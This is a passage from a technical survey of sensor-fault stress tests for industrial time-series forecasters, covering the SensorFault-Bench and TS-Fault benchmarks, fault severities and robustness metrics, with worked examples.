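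Stretching and compression imitate a wrong sampling rate. SensorFault-Bench picks a stretch of readings half as long as the window, starting at reading a, and refills it from the same channel at a different speed:

x′ₐ₊ᵢ₋₁ = x(a − 1 + i/ρ), for i = 1, 2, …

Linear interpolation gives the values between readings, and any position past the end takes the last reading. The signal advances at half speed when ρ = 2 and at double speed when ρ = 0.5. Stretching by 2 from the fourth reading onward gives 20, 22, 26, 28, 30, 29, so the temperature seems to be near its peak when it has already fallen. Compressing by 2 from the same reading gives 20, 22, 26, 28, 24, 24.

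At full severity, compression advances the signal ten readings at a time and soon runs out of data, so in a window of 96 readings, at least 39 of the 48 altered readings are copies of the last one. Windmann and colleagues state that the test combines compression with holding the last value, and they also tried a version that preserves both ends of the altered stretch. The original version is an odd fault for a live system because it copies the newest value backwards in time, whereas a frozen sensor would fail to report that value.

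Readings can also arrive in the wrong order. Some networks use UDP, a protocol that does not restore the order of messages, and many sensors cannot timestamp their readings. If the third and fourth messages in the sequence 20, 22, 26, 30, 28, 24 change places, the channel reads 20, 22, 30, 26, 28, 24. In *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021) studied this fault in models that classify sensor signals, swapping between 1 and 20 percent of the readings and moving them by up to ten positions.

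### Frozen sensors and gaps

A frozen sensor repeats its last valid reading. If it freezes after the third reading, the channel becomes 20, 22, 26, 26, 26, 26. Broken wires, failed power supplies and strong magnetic fields can leave an output constant. But the constant need not be a recent reading. A dead sensor may return zero, and Sharma and colleagues describe a chlorophyll sensor whose readings were four to five times the actual concentration because its converter board was faulty.

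Severity means something different for this fault in each of the two benchmarks. In SensorFault-Bench, it sets how long the sensor stays frozen. Brandt and colleagues replace the whole channel with one value, and severity sets how far that value is above the training mean. At their lowest tested severity, 0.05, the example channel reads 21.2 °C throughout, which is plausible but already removes all information about the temperature. Higher severities make the value less plausible but remove no further information.

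Zero is also ambiguous. A dead thermometer's reading of 0 °C becomes −2.5 after standardization. If the tester instead writes zeros into the standardized data, the model receives the equivalent of 20 °C, an ordinary temperature.

Gaps differ from frozen sensors in that no reading arrives. A lost message may remove one reading, whereas maintenance or a power cut can interrupt every channel at once. SensorFault-Bench tests the second case, with a shared gap of up to half the window. A loose contact might interrupt the signal repeatedly, and Balaban and colleagues found reports of 2 to 10 dropouts in one data set.

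### Switches, valves and codes

Offsets and noise make no sense for a signal with a few permitted states. For example, a valve that is either closed (0) or open (1) cannot be 0.6 open. Windmann and colleagues therefore included two faults for discrete signals in their earlier forecasting benchmark. One sets the signal to an invalid state for a while, which could turn 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 7, 7, 7, 1. The other makes it oscillate between valid states, as in 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A range check detects the invalid state but not the oscillation, which might be detectable only by comparing the signal with the flow through the valve.

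SensorFault-Bench has no faults specific to discrete channels. Its only discrete channel is a code for wind direction in the Beijing air-quality data, which the benchmark exempts from every fault except gaps. Engineers at a plant with many valves and pumps need to add their own tests, with severity based on duration or the number of false switches, since standard deviations mean little for discrete signals.

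### Faults that involve several channels

Sensors that share a power supply, a cable or a converter can fail together. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every thermistor. Sharma and colleagues, however, found no correlation in space or time among the faults in four sensor networks. These findings are compatible, because failures may usually be independent where each device has its own battery, while a fault in a factory cabinet that serves forty instruments can affect all of them.

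Zhao and colleagues test forecasters with a subtler fault, in which each channel looks normal but the relation between channels is wrong. Their program selects a group of closely related channels and estimates how strongly and how late each one normally follows a leading channel. It then adds one event to the whole group but gives the followers false delays and strengths.

Suppose extra steam normally changes a tank's temperature by half as much, in standardized units, one reading later.

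| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event added to the steam flow | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal temperature response | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Injected response, one step later and reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

This fault makes steam and temperature fluctuate in ways that are ordinary for each channel but inconsistent with the link between them. It therefore specifically penalizes models that rely on relations between channels.

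Zhao and colleagues also let an error spread from one sensor to others. The root sensor drifts, saturates, freezes or rounds its readings too coarsely. If eₜ is its error, a downstream channel changes by

ζₜ = γ Σ k(ℓ)·eₜ₋d₋ℓ,

where γ is a gain, d a delay and k a set of weights that decay with ℓ and add up to 1. Take γ = 0.5, a delay of one reading, and weights of ⅔ and ⅓. A 6 °C error that begins at the second reading then shifts the other channel by 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3. The larger this shift, the more often the downstream channel also loses readings.

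Zhao and colleagues describe the system's downstream state as changing too, yet they keep the recorded future as the correct answer. A controller that acts on a false reading can change the real future, as in the fermenter, and the recorded future is then no longer correct. Windmann and colleagues exclude cascades from SensorFault-Bench for this reason. The formula is still sound where only measurements are linked. For example, a gas meter that corrects its reading for temperature can pass a thermometer's error into the flow channel without changing the actual gas flow.

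Zhao and colleagues point out that the order of successive faults can matter. If the temperature signal picks up a 6 °C offset and then passes through a converter that cannot report more than 30 °C, the result is 26, 28, 30, 30, 30, 30. If the signal passes through the converter first, the converter changes nothing, and the offset then gives 26, 28, 32, 36, 34, 30.

### What full severity means

SensorFault-Bench turns severity s, from 0 to 1, into a setting θ by moving in a straight line between a harmless value and the strongest one tested:

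θ(s) = θ₀ + s(θ₁ − θ₀).

| Fault | θ₀ | θ₁ | Full severity in the example channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 0 | 0.75 standard deviations | 6 °C |
| Attenuation | 1 | 0.25 | 8 °C above the mean becomes 2 °C above it |
| Noise | 0 | 1 standard deviation | scatter of 8 °C |
| Spike | 0 | 7.5 standard deviations | 60 °C |
| Stretching | 1 | 5 | half the window runs at a fifth of its speed |
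| Compression | 1 | 0.1 | half the window runs ten times too fast |
| Frozen sensor | 0 | 1 | every reading after the first repeats it |
| Gap in all channels | 0 | 0.5 | half the window is missing |

Severity also sets how many channels fail, except for gaps, which always affect all of them. Out of m continuous channels, the number affected at any severity above zero is

1 + ⌊s(⌈m/2⌉ − 1)⌋,

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With seven channels, two are affected at severity 0.5 and four at severity 1. Raising the severity from 0.5 to 1 thus doubles the offset in each channel and the number of channels, and the offsets add up to four times as much. An engineer who sees the error rise steeply along this scale cannot tell which of the two changes is responsible. Windmann and colleagues ran a separate test that holds the share of affected channels fixed, which separates them.

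Equal severity does not make different faults equally serious. A spike of 7.5 standard deviations and a gap of half the window share the top severity only because each is the strongest tested of its type. Windmann and colleagues say that published magnitudes informed some of the endpoints, and that they chose the limits for timing faults purely for stress testing.

### Degrees instead of standard deviations

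The DHT11, one of the sensors that Attarha and Förster used, has a specified accuracy of ±2 °C. SensorFault-Bench's largest offset in the example channel is 6 °C, so a severity of one third corresponds to the specified accuracy. Only greater severities represent a sensor that is less accurate than specified.

The same sensor could monitor a room where a controller keeps the standard deviation of the temperature at 0.5 °C. Full severity is then an offset of 0.375 °C, less than a fifth of the error that the data sheet permits. A model could therefore pass at every severity and still fail with a sensor that meets its specification. For any channel with a standard deviation below about 2.7 °C, even SensorFault-Bench's largest offset is within this sensor's permitted error.

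Windmann and colleagues acknowledge that equal normalized severities do not necessarily mean equal physical errors. Operators assessing their own plant's thermometers therefore need limits in degrees.

Published magnitudes are a starting point. Balaban and colleagues compiled the following from earlier studies:

| Fault | Reported range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 1.2–60% of the nominal value | 20% |
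| Drift, at its end | 6–75% of the nominal value | 29% |
| Attenuation | factor of 0.3–0.7 | 0.45 |
| Amplification | factor of 2.5–4.8 | 3.28 |
| Noise, peak to peak | 2.5–250% of the nominal value | 20% |

If the example channel's nominal value is its mean of 20 °C, the offsets range from 0.24 to 12 °C, with a median of 4 °C. On SensorFault-Bench's scale, these are severities from 0.04 to 2, with a median of 0.67, so the largest reported offset is twice the largest the benchmark tests. The benchmark's scored faults also omit amplification, which Brandt and colleagues test up to a factor of 3.

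These figures deserve some caution because Balaban and colleagues found very few reports of actual sensor faults, and the ranges mix air flow, fuel flow, rotor speed and other quantities. Percentages are also a bad way to express temperature errors because the size of the error depends on the temperature scale. Twenty percent of 80 °F is 16 °F, an error of 8.9 °C, but 20 percent of the same temperature in Celsius, 26.7 °C, is only 5.3 °C.

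### Choosing severities for one plant

An engineer who knows the size of an error e in physical units can convert it to a severity for SensorFault-Bench's offset with the formula e/(0.75σ). A resistance thermometer that drifts by 3 °C a year and is calibrated yearly could be 3 °C wrong just before each calibration, which is a severity of 0.5 in the example channel. The severity can also exceed 1. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), a study of fault detection in aircraft, specifies offsets of 5 to 10 degrees in the sensor for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle normally varied with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the severities would be 3.3 to 6.7, and the tester would have to extend the scale.

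Data sheets mostly describe healthy sensors. They give a lower limit for a fault and sometimes a rate at which the error wanders. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) shows how to use such a rate in a simulation of a small aircraft. If the offset changes with a standard deviation of x over t seconds, the model treats it as a random walk with strength

σᵤ = x/√t.

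For a gyroscope whose offset typically shifts by 0.01 degrees per hour over 100 seconds, σᵤ is 0.001. Over 400 seconds, four times as long, the typical shift doubles to 0.001 × √400 = 0.02 degrees per hour. Real offsets don't quite follow a random walk, as the paper notes, so extrapolating from 100 seconds to a year would be unwise.

Maintenance logs are better evidence of a particular plant's faults. When technicians record the error they find before recalibrating a probe, a few years of visits give a distribution of signed offsets. The sign is easy to overlook because both benchmarks add only positive offsets in their standard tests. The thermocouple with the failing bond reads too low, so tests for a plant with this problem should include negative offsets. Logs also show how long a frozen sensor usually goes unnoticed, and so how much of a window it can fill.

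The best source of perturbations is a fault recorded while a trustworthy second sensor was running beside the faulty one. An engineer can fit β, α and the noise level by regressing the faulty readings on the reference, or add the recorded errors directly to other windows. Such records are rare and may cover few kinds of fault, so formulas remain useful.

Estimating how often faults occur requires separate evidence. Sharma and colleagues found faults in fewer than 0.01 percent of the samples from one six-month deployment and in nearly 20 percent of the samples from a three-month deployment. SensorFault-Bench draws severities evenly between 0 and 1, but the faults in any given plant are unlikely to follow that distribution.

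### How preprocessing changes a fault

Software between the sensor and the model fills gaps, removes outliers and averages readings, so the model receives whatever fault remains. Suppose the fourth and fifth temperatures, 30 and 28 °C, are missing.

| Treatment of the gap | What the model receives (°C) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 20, 22, 26, 26, 26, 24 |
| Draw a straight line across the gap | 20, 22, 26, 25.3, 24.7, 24 |
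| Insert the training mean | 20, 22, 26, 20, 20, 24 |
| Insert zero | 20, 22, 26, 0, 0, 24 |

The first treatment makes the gap look like a frozen sensor. SensorFault-Bench uses it by default because it is common in live systems, so both of the benchmark's availability faults give the model constant stretches. The two faults differ only in how many channels freeze, whether they freeze together, and for how long. A straight line across the gap gives a smoother result but needs the reading after the gap, which a live system doesn't have until the sensor reports again. Benedick and colleagues replaced each lost reading with the average of its neighbours, which has the same drawback. All four treatments miss the peak of 30 °C, and the last also adds two large errors.

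Data that a benchmark treats as clean can also contain repeated values. Windmann and colleagues filled gaps of up to three days in some input channels of the Beijing data by repeating the last value. A four-day window treated as clean could therefore contain a channel that stays constant for three days. Because these stretches look like a frozen sensor, a model trained on them may appear more robust to that fault than one trained on complete records.

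Averaging shrinks brief spikes and independent noise but leaves constant offsets unchanged. The wind-turbine data in SensorFault-Bench consist of hourly means of six 10-minute values. If a plant processed its temperatures this way, a 60 °C spike in one raw value would raise the hourly mean by only 10 °C, and independent noise of 8 °C would shrink to about 3.3 °C, while an offset of 6 °C would stay at 6 °C. A tester who adds a 60 °C spike to the hourly data is therefore simulating a 360 °C error in one raw value, or a 60 °C error in all six. Where raw data exist, it is better to inject the fault into them and then run the plant's own preprocessing.

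Software can also mark missing readings by adding an input channel that contains 1 for a filled value and 0 for a real one. SensorFault-Bench does not provide this information, so it does not test forecasters built to use it. Such a channel helps with gaps, but it helps with frozen sensors only if a separate detector flags them, because they keep sending plausible numbers.

When a detector flags a channel, replacing the channel's values with their training mean can work very well if the model has learned to handle the replacement. Brandt and colleagues trained one soft sensor while blanking out whole channels at random. When a flagged channel was set to its mean, the model's error averaged 3.4 percent above its error on clean inputs over nine datasets, compared with 48 percent above over all ten injected faults. However, the training raised the model's error on clean inputs, and the result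 depends on a reliable detector.

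## Scores for the damage a perturbation does

A stress test evaluates models on windows into which a tester has injected defined faults. It measures at least two errors for each model, the clean error on the unperturbed windows and the fault-time error on the same windows with the fault. Researchers combine these errors in several ways, and the method they choose can change which of two models ranks higher.

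### Increase, ratio and fault-time error

The simplest score is the absolute increase, which is the fault-time error minus the clean error. The *degradation ratio* is the fault-time error divided by the clean error, so a ratio of 1 means the fault did not change the error. Zhao and colleagues also report the relative degradation, which is the ratio minus 1, as a percentage.

The three models below are invented, and the errors are mean squared errors on a standardized target. The constant model always predicts the training average, so its error is about 1, the variance of the target.

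| Model | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

B's error increases less than A's and its ratio is better, but its error during the fault is twice as large. The constant model scores perfectly on both measures of change but has the largest errors. Of the three, A is the best choice for an operator because it is the most accurate with or without the fault.

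Real forecasters show the same reversal. On road-traffic data in SensorFault-Bench, a method that repeats the previous day's values has a ratio of 1.21, against 1.68 for PatchTST, a neural network. But the repeating method already has an error of 1.27 on clean data, so its error during faults is 1.54, about twice PatchTST's 0.76.

The reason is simple algebra. If a model's clean error on a window is e and the fault moves its prediction by d, the squared error becomes e² + 2ed + d². When the middle term averages to zero over the test windows,

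ratio = 1 + (mean of d²) / (clean mean squared error).

Two models whose predictions move equally far therefore get different ratios if one is more accurate. With a mean d² of 0.10, a clean error of 0.10 gives a ratio of 2, and a clean error of 0.50 gives 1.2. A developer can also improve the ratio by making a model less accurate. If A's errors average zero both with and without the fault, adding 0.5 to every prediction raises both mean squared errors by 0.25, and the ratio falls from 3 to 0.55/0.35, or about 1.6.

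Zhao and colleagues warn about small clean errors for this reason. Their N-BEATS and FEDformer forecasters had similar average increases of 21.1 and 23.2, but average ratios of 55 and 23. N-BEATS's clean error was less than half of FEDformer's.

Fault-time error has a different weakness, because it mixes inaccuracy with sensitivity to faults. A model with an error of 0.30 both with and without faults has the same fault-time error as A. Repairing the sensors would cut A's error by two thirds but leave the other model's error unchanged, so an engineer deciding whether to buy better probes needs the clean error too.

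Ratios also depend on the error measure, so ratios from two studies are comparable only if both use the same one. If A's errors are reported as root mean squared errors, its ratio is √3, or about 1.7, instead of 3.

### Worst-scenario degradation

Windmann and colleagues report three numbers for each forecaster in SensorFault-Bench. For each of the eight faults p, they average the mean squared error over severities drawn evenly from 0 to 1, which gives MSEₚ. With MSE_c for the clean error, the worst-scenario degradation is

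D_w = the largest value of MSEₚ / MSE_c.

The other two numbers are the clean error, MSE_c, and the largest MSE_p, called MSE_w. Each model has only one clean error, so the fault that produces MSE_w also produces the largest ratio, D_w, and MSE_w equals D_w times MSE_c. Any two of the numbers determine the third, but printing all three is still sensible because a flattering ratio is then harder to quote alone.

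The worst fault can differ between models, so comparing MSE_w values may mean comparing one forecaster's error under noise with another's under a frozen sensor. An engineer who knows which fault a plant usually has should compare the models' errors under that fault, as Windmann and colleagues advise.

Average error over many targets can hide a local failure. The traffic task has 862 target channels. If a fault raised the error in one of them from 0.5 to 50, the average would rise by less than 0.06. Windmann and colleagues therefore say that deciding whether to deploy a model requires knowing the error for each channel and each forecast horizon.

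Another approach divides a model's error under a fault by the error of a fixed reference model under the same fault. If a software update doubles a model's error with and without faults, its degradation ratio stays the same, but its error relative to the reference doubles. The drawback is that the reference affects which fault looks worst. Suppose a model's error is 0.30 under noise and 0.25 under gaps, and the reference's errors are 0.60 and 0.40. The quotients are 0.50 and 0.63, so gaps look worse, although the model is less accurate under noise. In SensorFault-Bench, this method and the degradation ratio agreed on the worst fault in fewer than half of cases.

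Windmann and colleagues also tried fitting a curve that predicts a model's error during a fault from its error on clean data, then scoring each model by how far its error during the fault falls below the curve. In principle, this separates sensitivity to faults from accuracy on clean data. They consider the fit fragile because there are only seven models per dataset.

### Averaging over severity

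Worst-scenario degradation takes the worst case over fault types only. Within each type, it averages over severities, and very different models can have the same average. For example, a hypothetical model C, whose error is unaffected up to severity 0.8 and then jumps to six times the clean error, has the same average as a hypothetical model D, whose error rises steadily from one to three times the clean error.

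| Severities in the score | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| All, weighted equally | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All, with more weight on mild faults | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Full severity only | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Only up to 0.5, weighted equally | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The second row weights severity s by 2(1 − s), which lowers the mean severity from 1/2 to 1/3. When Windmann and colleagues applied this weighting, the model with the lowest degradation stayed the same on all four datasets, but the model with the lowest fault-time error changed on two.

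Averaging over severities makes a score less dependent on the strongest fault the tester chose than a test at full severity alone would be, but it does not remove that dependence. C would have looked perfect if the tester had stopped at its threshold of 0.8. Zhao and colleagues define an average risk and a worst-case risk, which is the expected error at the most harmful setting of a fault, though their summary tables give the average. A plot of error against severity is more useful than either number if the engineer can mark on it the largest fault likely to occur in the plant.

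### Combining several faults

In their 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues turn the ratio upside down, so that higher is better. For each window and severity, the *relative performance* is

(clean error + ε) / (fault-time error + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They integrate this over severity from 0 to 1 and average over windows, which gives each fault a score near 1 if it does little harm and near 0 if the forecast collapses. The overall robustness score is the product over ten faults.

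The product of a model's scores doesn't show whether the model loses a little under every fault or a lot under one. Ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, as do nine scores of 1 and one of 0.35. The product also shrinks as testers add faults, so twenty scores of 0.9 give 0.12. Taking the nth root of a product of n scores makes such results comparable, giving 0.9 for both the ten scores and the twenty. With or without the root, gains can cancel losses. A fault occasionally improves a forecast by accident, as hiding more of the input sometimes did in these tests, and a score of 1.25 for one fault offsets a score of 0.8 for another.

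Windmann and colleagues chose the product because a plain average might dilute a complete failure, while the minimum would ignore gradual losses under the other faults. In SensorFault-Bench they switched to the score under the worst fault. They argue that nobody has estimated how often each fault occurs, so an average would have to assume that all faults are equally common. Using the worst fault avoids this assumption, but it gives full weight to one fault, however rare.

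When maintenance logs show how common each fault is, weighting the faults by frequency can change which model is better. Suppose two models have the same clean error. The first has a ratio of 2.0 under offsets and 1.1 under gaps, and the second has 1.2 and 3.0. The first model is better if they are judged by their worst fault. But if offsets account for 95 percent of the time with faults and gaps for the rest, the average ratios are 1.96 and 1.29, so the second model is better for that plant unless the rare gaps are especially harmful.

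Medians can hide serious failures, because fewer than half of the results can be arbitrarily bad without changing the median. Zhao and colleagues rank forecasters by median relative degradation because a few extreme cases dominate the averages. A method that repeats the last recorded value ranked fourth of 21. It also had the largest error on clean data and the fourth-largest mean error during faults. Two of the four fault families barely changed its error, while the other two increased it many times over.

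### Dividing before or after averaging

The two benchmarks by Windmann and colleagues also average in a different order. The 2025 score divides the errors window by window and then averages the results, whereas SensorFault-Bench averages the errors first and divides once. Consider two windows:

| | Clean error | Fault-time error | Clean / fault-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
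| Window 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The mean of the two quotients, 0.1 and 1, is 0.55, which suggests serious damage. Dividing the mean fault-free error (0.505) by the mean error during the fault (coincidentally also 0.55) gives 0.92, which suggests very little. Inverting the quotients to 10 and 1 before averaging gives a third answer, 5.5.

The low score comes entirely from window 1, where the prediction is still fairly good. If these are squared errors, the prediction there is off by 0.32 with the fault, while in window 2 it is off by 1.00 even without one. The fault doesn't move either prediction into or out of a ±0.5 tolerance band. Averaging the errors before dividing is therefore the better default for judging overall error. Individual quotients are still useful for finding windows where a fault makes an accurate model less accurate.

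Such quotients also depend on ε when a clean error is close to zero. If a fault raises an error from 0 to 0.01, the relative performance is 0.09 with ε = 0.001 but 0.50 with ε = 0.01. Even a poor model sometimes has a clean error near zero by chance.

### Distance from the truth or from the clean prediction

Pal and colleagues define robustness as a limit on how far a perturbation moves the prediction from the clean prediction, but they score their networks with a band around the true value. The difference matters for the invented battery model, which predicts a charge of 59.6 percent, or 55.6 percent when the thermometer reads 5 °C too high. The table shows three possible true values for the charge.

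| True charge (%) | Clean error | Error with the fault | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | −0.4 | −4.4 | −4 |
| 57.6 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −4 |
| 55.6 | +4.0 | 0.0 | −4 |

The prediction moves by 4 points each time, but the size of the error rises elevenfold in the first case, stays the same in the second and falls to zero in the third. An error-based score on a few windows can therefore make a sensitive model look robust. Over many windows, movements towards and away from the truth tend to cancel, and the increase in mean squared error approaches the mean squared change in the prediction. The ratio formula relies on the same algebra, which fails if the fault systematically pushes predictions towards the truth or away from it.

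Measuring the change in predictions has the advantage of needing no true values. In the penicillin simulator, only one sensor reading in 60 coincides with a laboratory sample. An engineer can inject a fault into all the windows and see how far the predictions move, then use the labelled windows to measure the errors.

### The share of predictions inside a tolerance band

Mean squared error can be the same for one large error and many small ones. If one of 100 predictions is off by 10 and the rest are exact, the mean squared error is 1, the same as if every prediction were off by 1. The share of predictions inside the tolerance band distinguishes the two cases. With a band of ±2, it is 99 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. The band can be set in the units that operators use, such as percentage points of charge.

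In a stress test, this score is the share of faulted windows whose prediction falls inside the band. Pal and colleagues instead consider the full range of outputs a network might return when its inputs vary within set limits. Their percentage sample robustness is the share of time steps when this entire range lies inside the band. Their percentage overlap robustness gives partial credit by taking the fraction of the range that lies inside the band at each time step and averaging these fractions.

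If the allowed range is 0.45 to 0.55 and the possible range is 0.47 to 0.57, the possible range is not fully contained, so this time step scores 0 on full containment. The ranges overlap from 0.47 to 0.55, a width of 0.08. The possible range is 0.10 wide, so the overlap score is 80 percent. With 2.5 percent noise on all five channels, the battery network of Pal and colleagues showed almost as large a gap, scoring 0 on full containment and 74 percent on overlap.

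They recommend full containment where an application needs a conservative test, and overlap where it can tolerate some loss of performance. The overlap score has problems that go beyond leniency, however. It is not a probability, because the possible range does not show how often each output occurs. A frozen sensor might produce 0.57 every time. Nor does the score reliably fall as the model gets worse:

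| Possible range | Largest distance outside the band | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47–0.57 | 0.02 | 80% |
| 0.53–0.57 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.56–0.57 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 0.30–0.70 | 0.15 | 25% |

The first three models can miss the band by the same amount, yet the one with the most variable output scores highest. The last model can miss by far more and still score higher than the third. If the output cannot vary, the formula divides by zero. Reporting full containment and the largest distance outside the band would avoid these problems.

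Any score that reports a share of time steps also leaves out how the misses are arranged. Ten misses in 100 steps could be isolated or form one continuous failure. An operator may hardly notice isolated misses, but a continuous failure could spoil a batch, so the longest run of misses is worth reporting too.

### Too high or too low

The scores so far treat overestimates and underestimates alike. Pal and colleagues, for example, accept an estimate of a jet engine's remaining life if it is within 10 cycles of the true value. They would therefore accept an estimate 9 cycles too high and reject one 11 cycles too low, although an overestimate is more dangerous.

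One remedy is an uneven band, for instance from 20 cycles below the true life to 5 above it. Another is to penalize overestimates more than underestimates. If the penalty is 5 units per cycle of overestimation and 1 per cycle of underestimation, a fault that makes every prediction 20 cycles too high adds 100 units per engine, and one that makes every prediction 20 cycles too low adds 20, although the mean squared error is 400 in both cases.

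A widely used score for simulated jet engines, from a 2008 prognostics competition, has a penalty that grows exponentially with the error. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, in cycles, the penalty is e^(d/10) − 1 for overestimates and e^(−d/13) − 1 for underestimates. An overestimate of 40 cycles adds 54 points, while an underestimate of the same size adds 21. An overestimate of 80 cycles adds 2,980 points, as much as about 56 overestimates of 40, so the error on a single engine can determine the result of a whole test.

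The sign of the injected fault matters when predicting too high and predicting too low do unequal harm. In a linear model, offsets of +5 °C and −5 °C move the prediction equally far in opposite directions. A tester who injects only positive offsets, as the main benchmarks do by default, may therefore see only the less harmful kind of error. Testing both signs and reporting the average signed error for each would reveal the more harmful kind too.

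### Prediction intervals under faults

Some models return a range instead of a single number, for example "between 56 and 63 percent charged, with 90 percent confidence". The *coverage* of these prediction intervals is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the interval. If a model's 90 percent intervals have 90 percent coverage on clean windows but much less during a fault, its stated confidence is too high when operators most need it to be accurate. SensorFault-Bench and the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues score only single-valued forecasts, so they don't measure coverage.

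A perturbation can greatly reduce a prediction interval's coverage. Suppose the battery model's clean errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. An interval of ±3.3 points around the prediction then contains the true value 90 percent of the time. If a drifting thermometer lowers every prediction by 4 points and the interval's width stays the same, coverage drops to 36 percent.

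A model could restore coverage by returning wider intervals. With ±8 points, coverage under the same fault would be 98 percent. But very wide intervals always have high coverage, so a test also has to report the width. The *interval score* combines the two. For a 90 percent interval, it is the width plus 20 times any distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and lower is better. When the true value is 60 and the faulty prediction is 55.6, the ±3.3 interval scores 6.6 + 20 × 1.1 = 28.6, and the ±8 interval scores 16. On the clean window, the narrow interval is better, with a score of 6.6 against 16. A good model would therefore widen its intervals only when something is wrong, which requires some sign of the fault in its inputs.

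*Conformal prediction*, a common method, sets the width of a prediction interval from the errors on a separate set of labelled windows. With 99 such windows, extending the interval by the 90th-smallest absolute error on each side of the prediction gives at least 90 percent coverage, provided that new windows come from the same source as the labelled ones. A new sensor fault breaks this condition, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

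Even when the labelled windows contain the right share of faults, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all windows. If 5 percent of windows are faulty and have 36 percent coverage, 93 percent coverage on the rest brings the total to 90 percent. A tester should therefore calculate coverage separately for each fault and severity. Adaptive versions of the method widen the intervals after a run of misses, but they need the true values first, which take hours to obtain for the penicillin concentration.

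## How stress tests are run and how models rank in them

Three benchmarks compare types of model under sensor faults: a 2025 benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, their later SensorFault-Bench, and TS-Fault by Zhao and colleagues. All three test forecasters rather than soft sensors. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the most accurate forecasters are also the most fragile, but how well the evidence supports this depends on how the tests work.

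### The steps of a test

1. Split the recording by time into training, validation and test data, with a gap between them.
2. Standardize all three parts with the means and standard deviations of the training data.
3. Train several versions of each model and keep the one with the lowest error on clean validation windows.
4. Draw test windows and calculate the model's clean error on them.
5. Inject one fault into copies of the same windows at a range of severities, and compare the predictions with the original targets.
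6. Do the same for every other fault.
7. Repeat the test with new random draws and with retrained models.

Windows overlap, so a random split would put near-copies of training windows into the test set. In the 2025 benchmark, an input window and its forecast together span 120 steps, and two such spans that start one step apart share 119 steps. Windmann and colleagues therefore cut each recording into continuous stretches, with 70 percent for training and 15 percent each for validation and testing. They also discarded 1 percent of the data at each boundary, which is about a week for their hourly transformer data.

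The clean and faulty inputs come from the same windows and share a target, so any change in error is due to the fault. SensorFault-Bench draws 10,000 test windows per dataset and reuses them for all eight faults, so no fault is tested on easier windows than another. The exception is missing data in the 2025 benchmark, where the model forecasts from the most recent readings available and so has to predict different steps. Windmann and colleagues attribute the occasional improvement under this fault to the data's periodicity, but the changed target may also contribute.

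Choosing a model on clean validation data simulates the situation of a developer who doesn't know which faults will occur. However, versions of a model with almost the same clean error can differ greatly under faults. In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST, a network that reads a series in short segments, three times on air-quality data from Beijing. The three versions had clean errors of 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but their degradation ratios under the worst fault were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35.

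They then looked at the training run that produced the 3.46. Fourteen versions had come within 3 percent of the best validation error. Four of these combined a wide network with a high learning rate. Their ratios averaged 2.39, and spikes were the worst fault. The other ten averaged 1.33, and noise was the worst. The two groups had average clean test errors of 0.340 and 0.336, so the developer could hardly have seen the difference in robustness from clean data.

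Such large differences between training runs were rare. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio varied by at most 0.12 over the three runs. Redrawing the test windows and faults without retraining changed the ratio less, by an average of at most 0.04 on any dataset. Retraining also took much more computing time, about 624 GPU hours for one full round compared with about 17 for the evaluation. The 2025 benchmark used a single random seed, so it didn't measure how much its scores would change with another training run.

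### Random or targeted placement

SensorFault-Bench places short faults at random, while TS-Fault places them in stretches that score as important for the forecast. This choice can greatly change the measured error. For example, if a forecaster repeats a channel's last reading, a spike of 7.5 standard deviations on that reading adds about 56 to the squared error. SensorFault-Bench puts the spike at one of 95 positions, so it hits the last reading in one window out of 95 on average, and the average increase is about 0.6. A tester who always put the spike on the last reading would report an increase of about 56.

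Random placement imitates a live system reasonably well for a spike, which moves through the window as new readings arrive and occupies each position once. It imitates a frozen sensor less well. When SensorFault-Bench freezes a channel for half the window, the frozen stretch has 48 possible starting points, and for all but one of them the sensor has recovered by the latest reading. Operators also need to know what happens while the sensor is still frozen, when the frozen stretch always includes the latest reading.

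Targeted placement has a different weakness, since faults may land on stretches of input that the tested model hardly uses. Zhao and colleagues find the important stretches partly with a reference model and then give every forecaster the same faulty windows. Under two of the four fault families, the forecaster that repeats the last reading had a median change in error of 0 percent, so those faults must rarely have touched the one reading it depends on.

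### DLinear and LSTM in the 2025 benchmark

Windmann and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with nine architectures. Their six datasets cover electricity consumption, an electrical transformer sampled at two rates, a water-circulation rig, a small water-treatment plant and a public water supply. Each fault affected 10 percent of the sensors. The table gives averages over the six datasets. A robustness score of 1 would mean the faults did not worsen the predictions.

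| Model | Type | Validation error | Test error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | linear | 0.217 | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Informer | attention | 0.220 | 0.355 | 0.475 |
| Transformer | attention | 0.220 | 0.358 | 0.475 |
| RIMs | recurrent, in modules | 0.238 | 0.387 | 0.589 |
| MLP | fully connected | 0.228 | 0.392 | 0.458 |
| TCN | convolutional | 0.247 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
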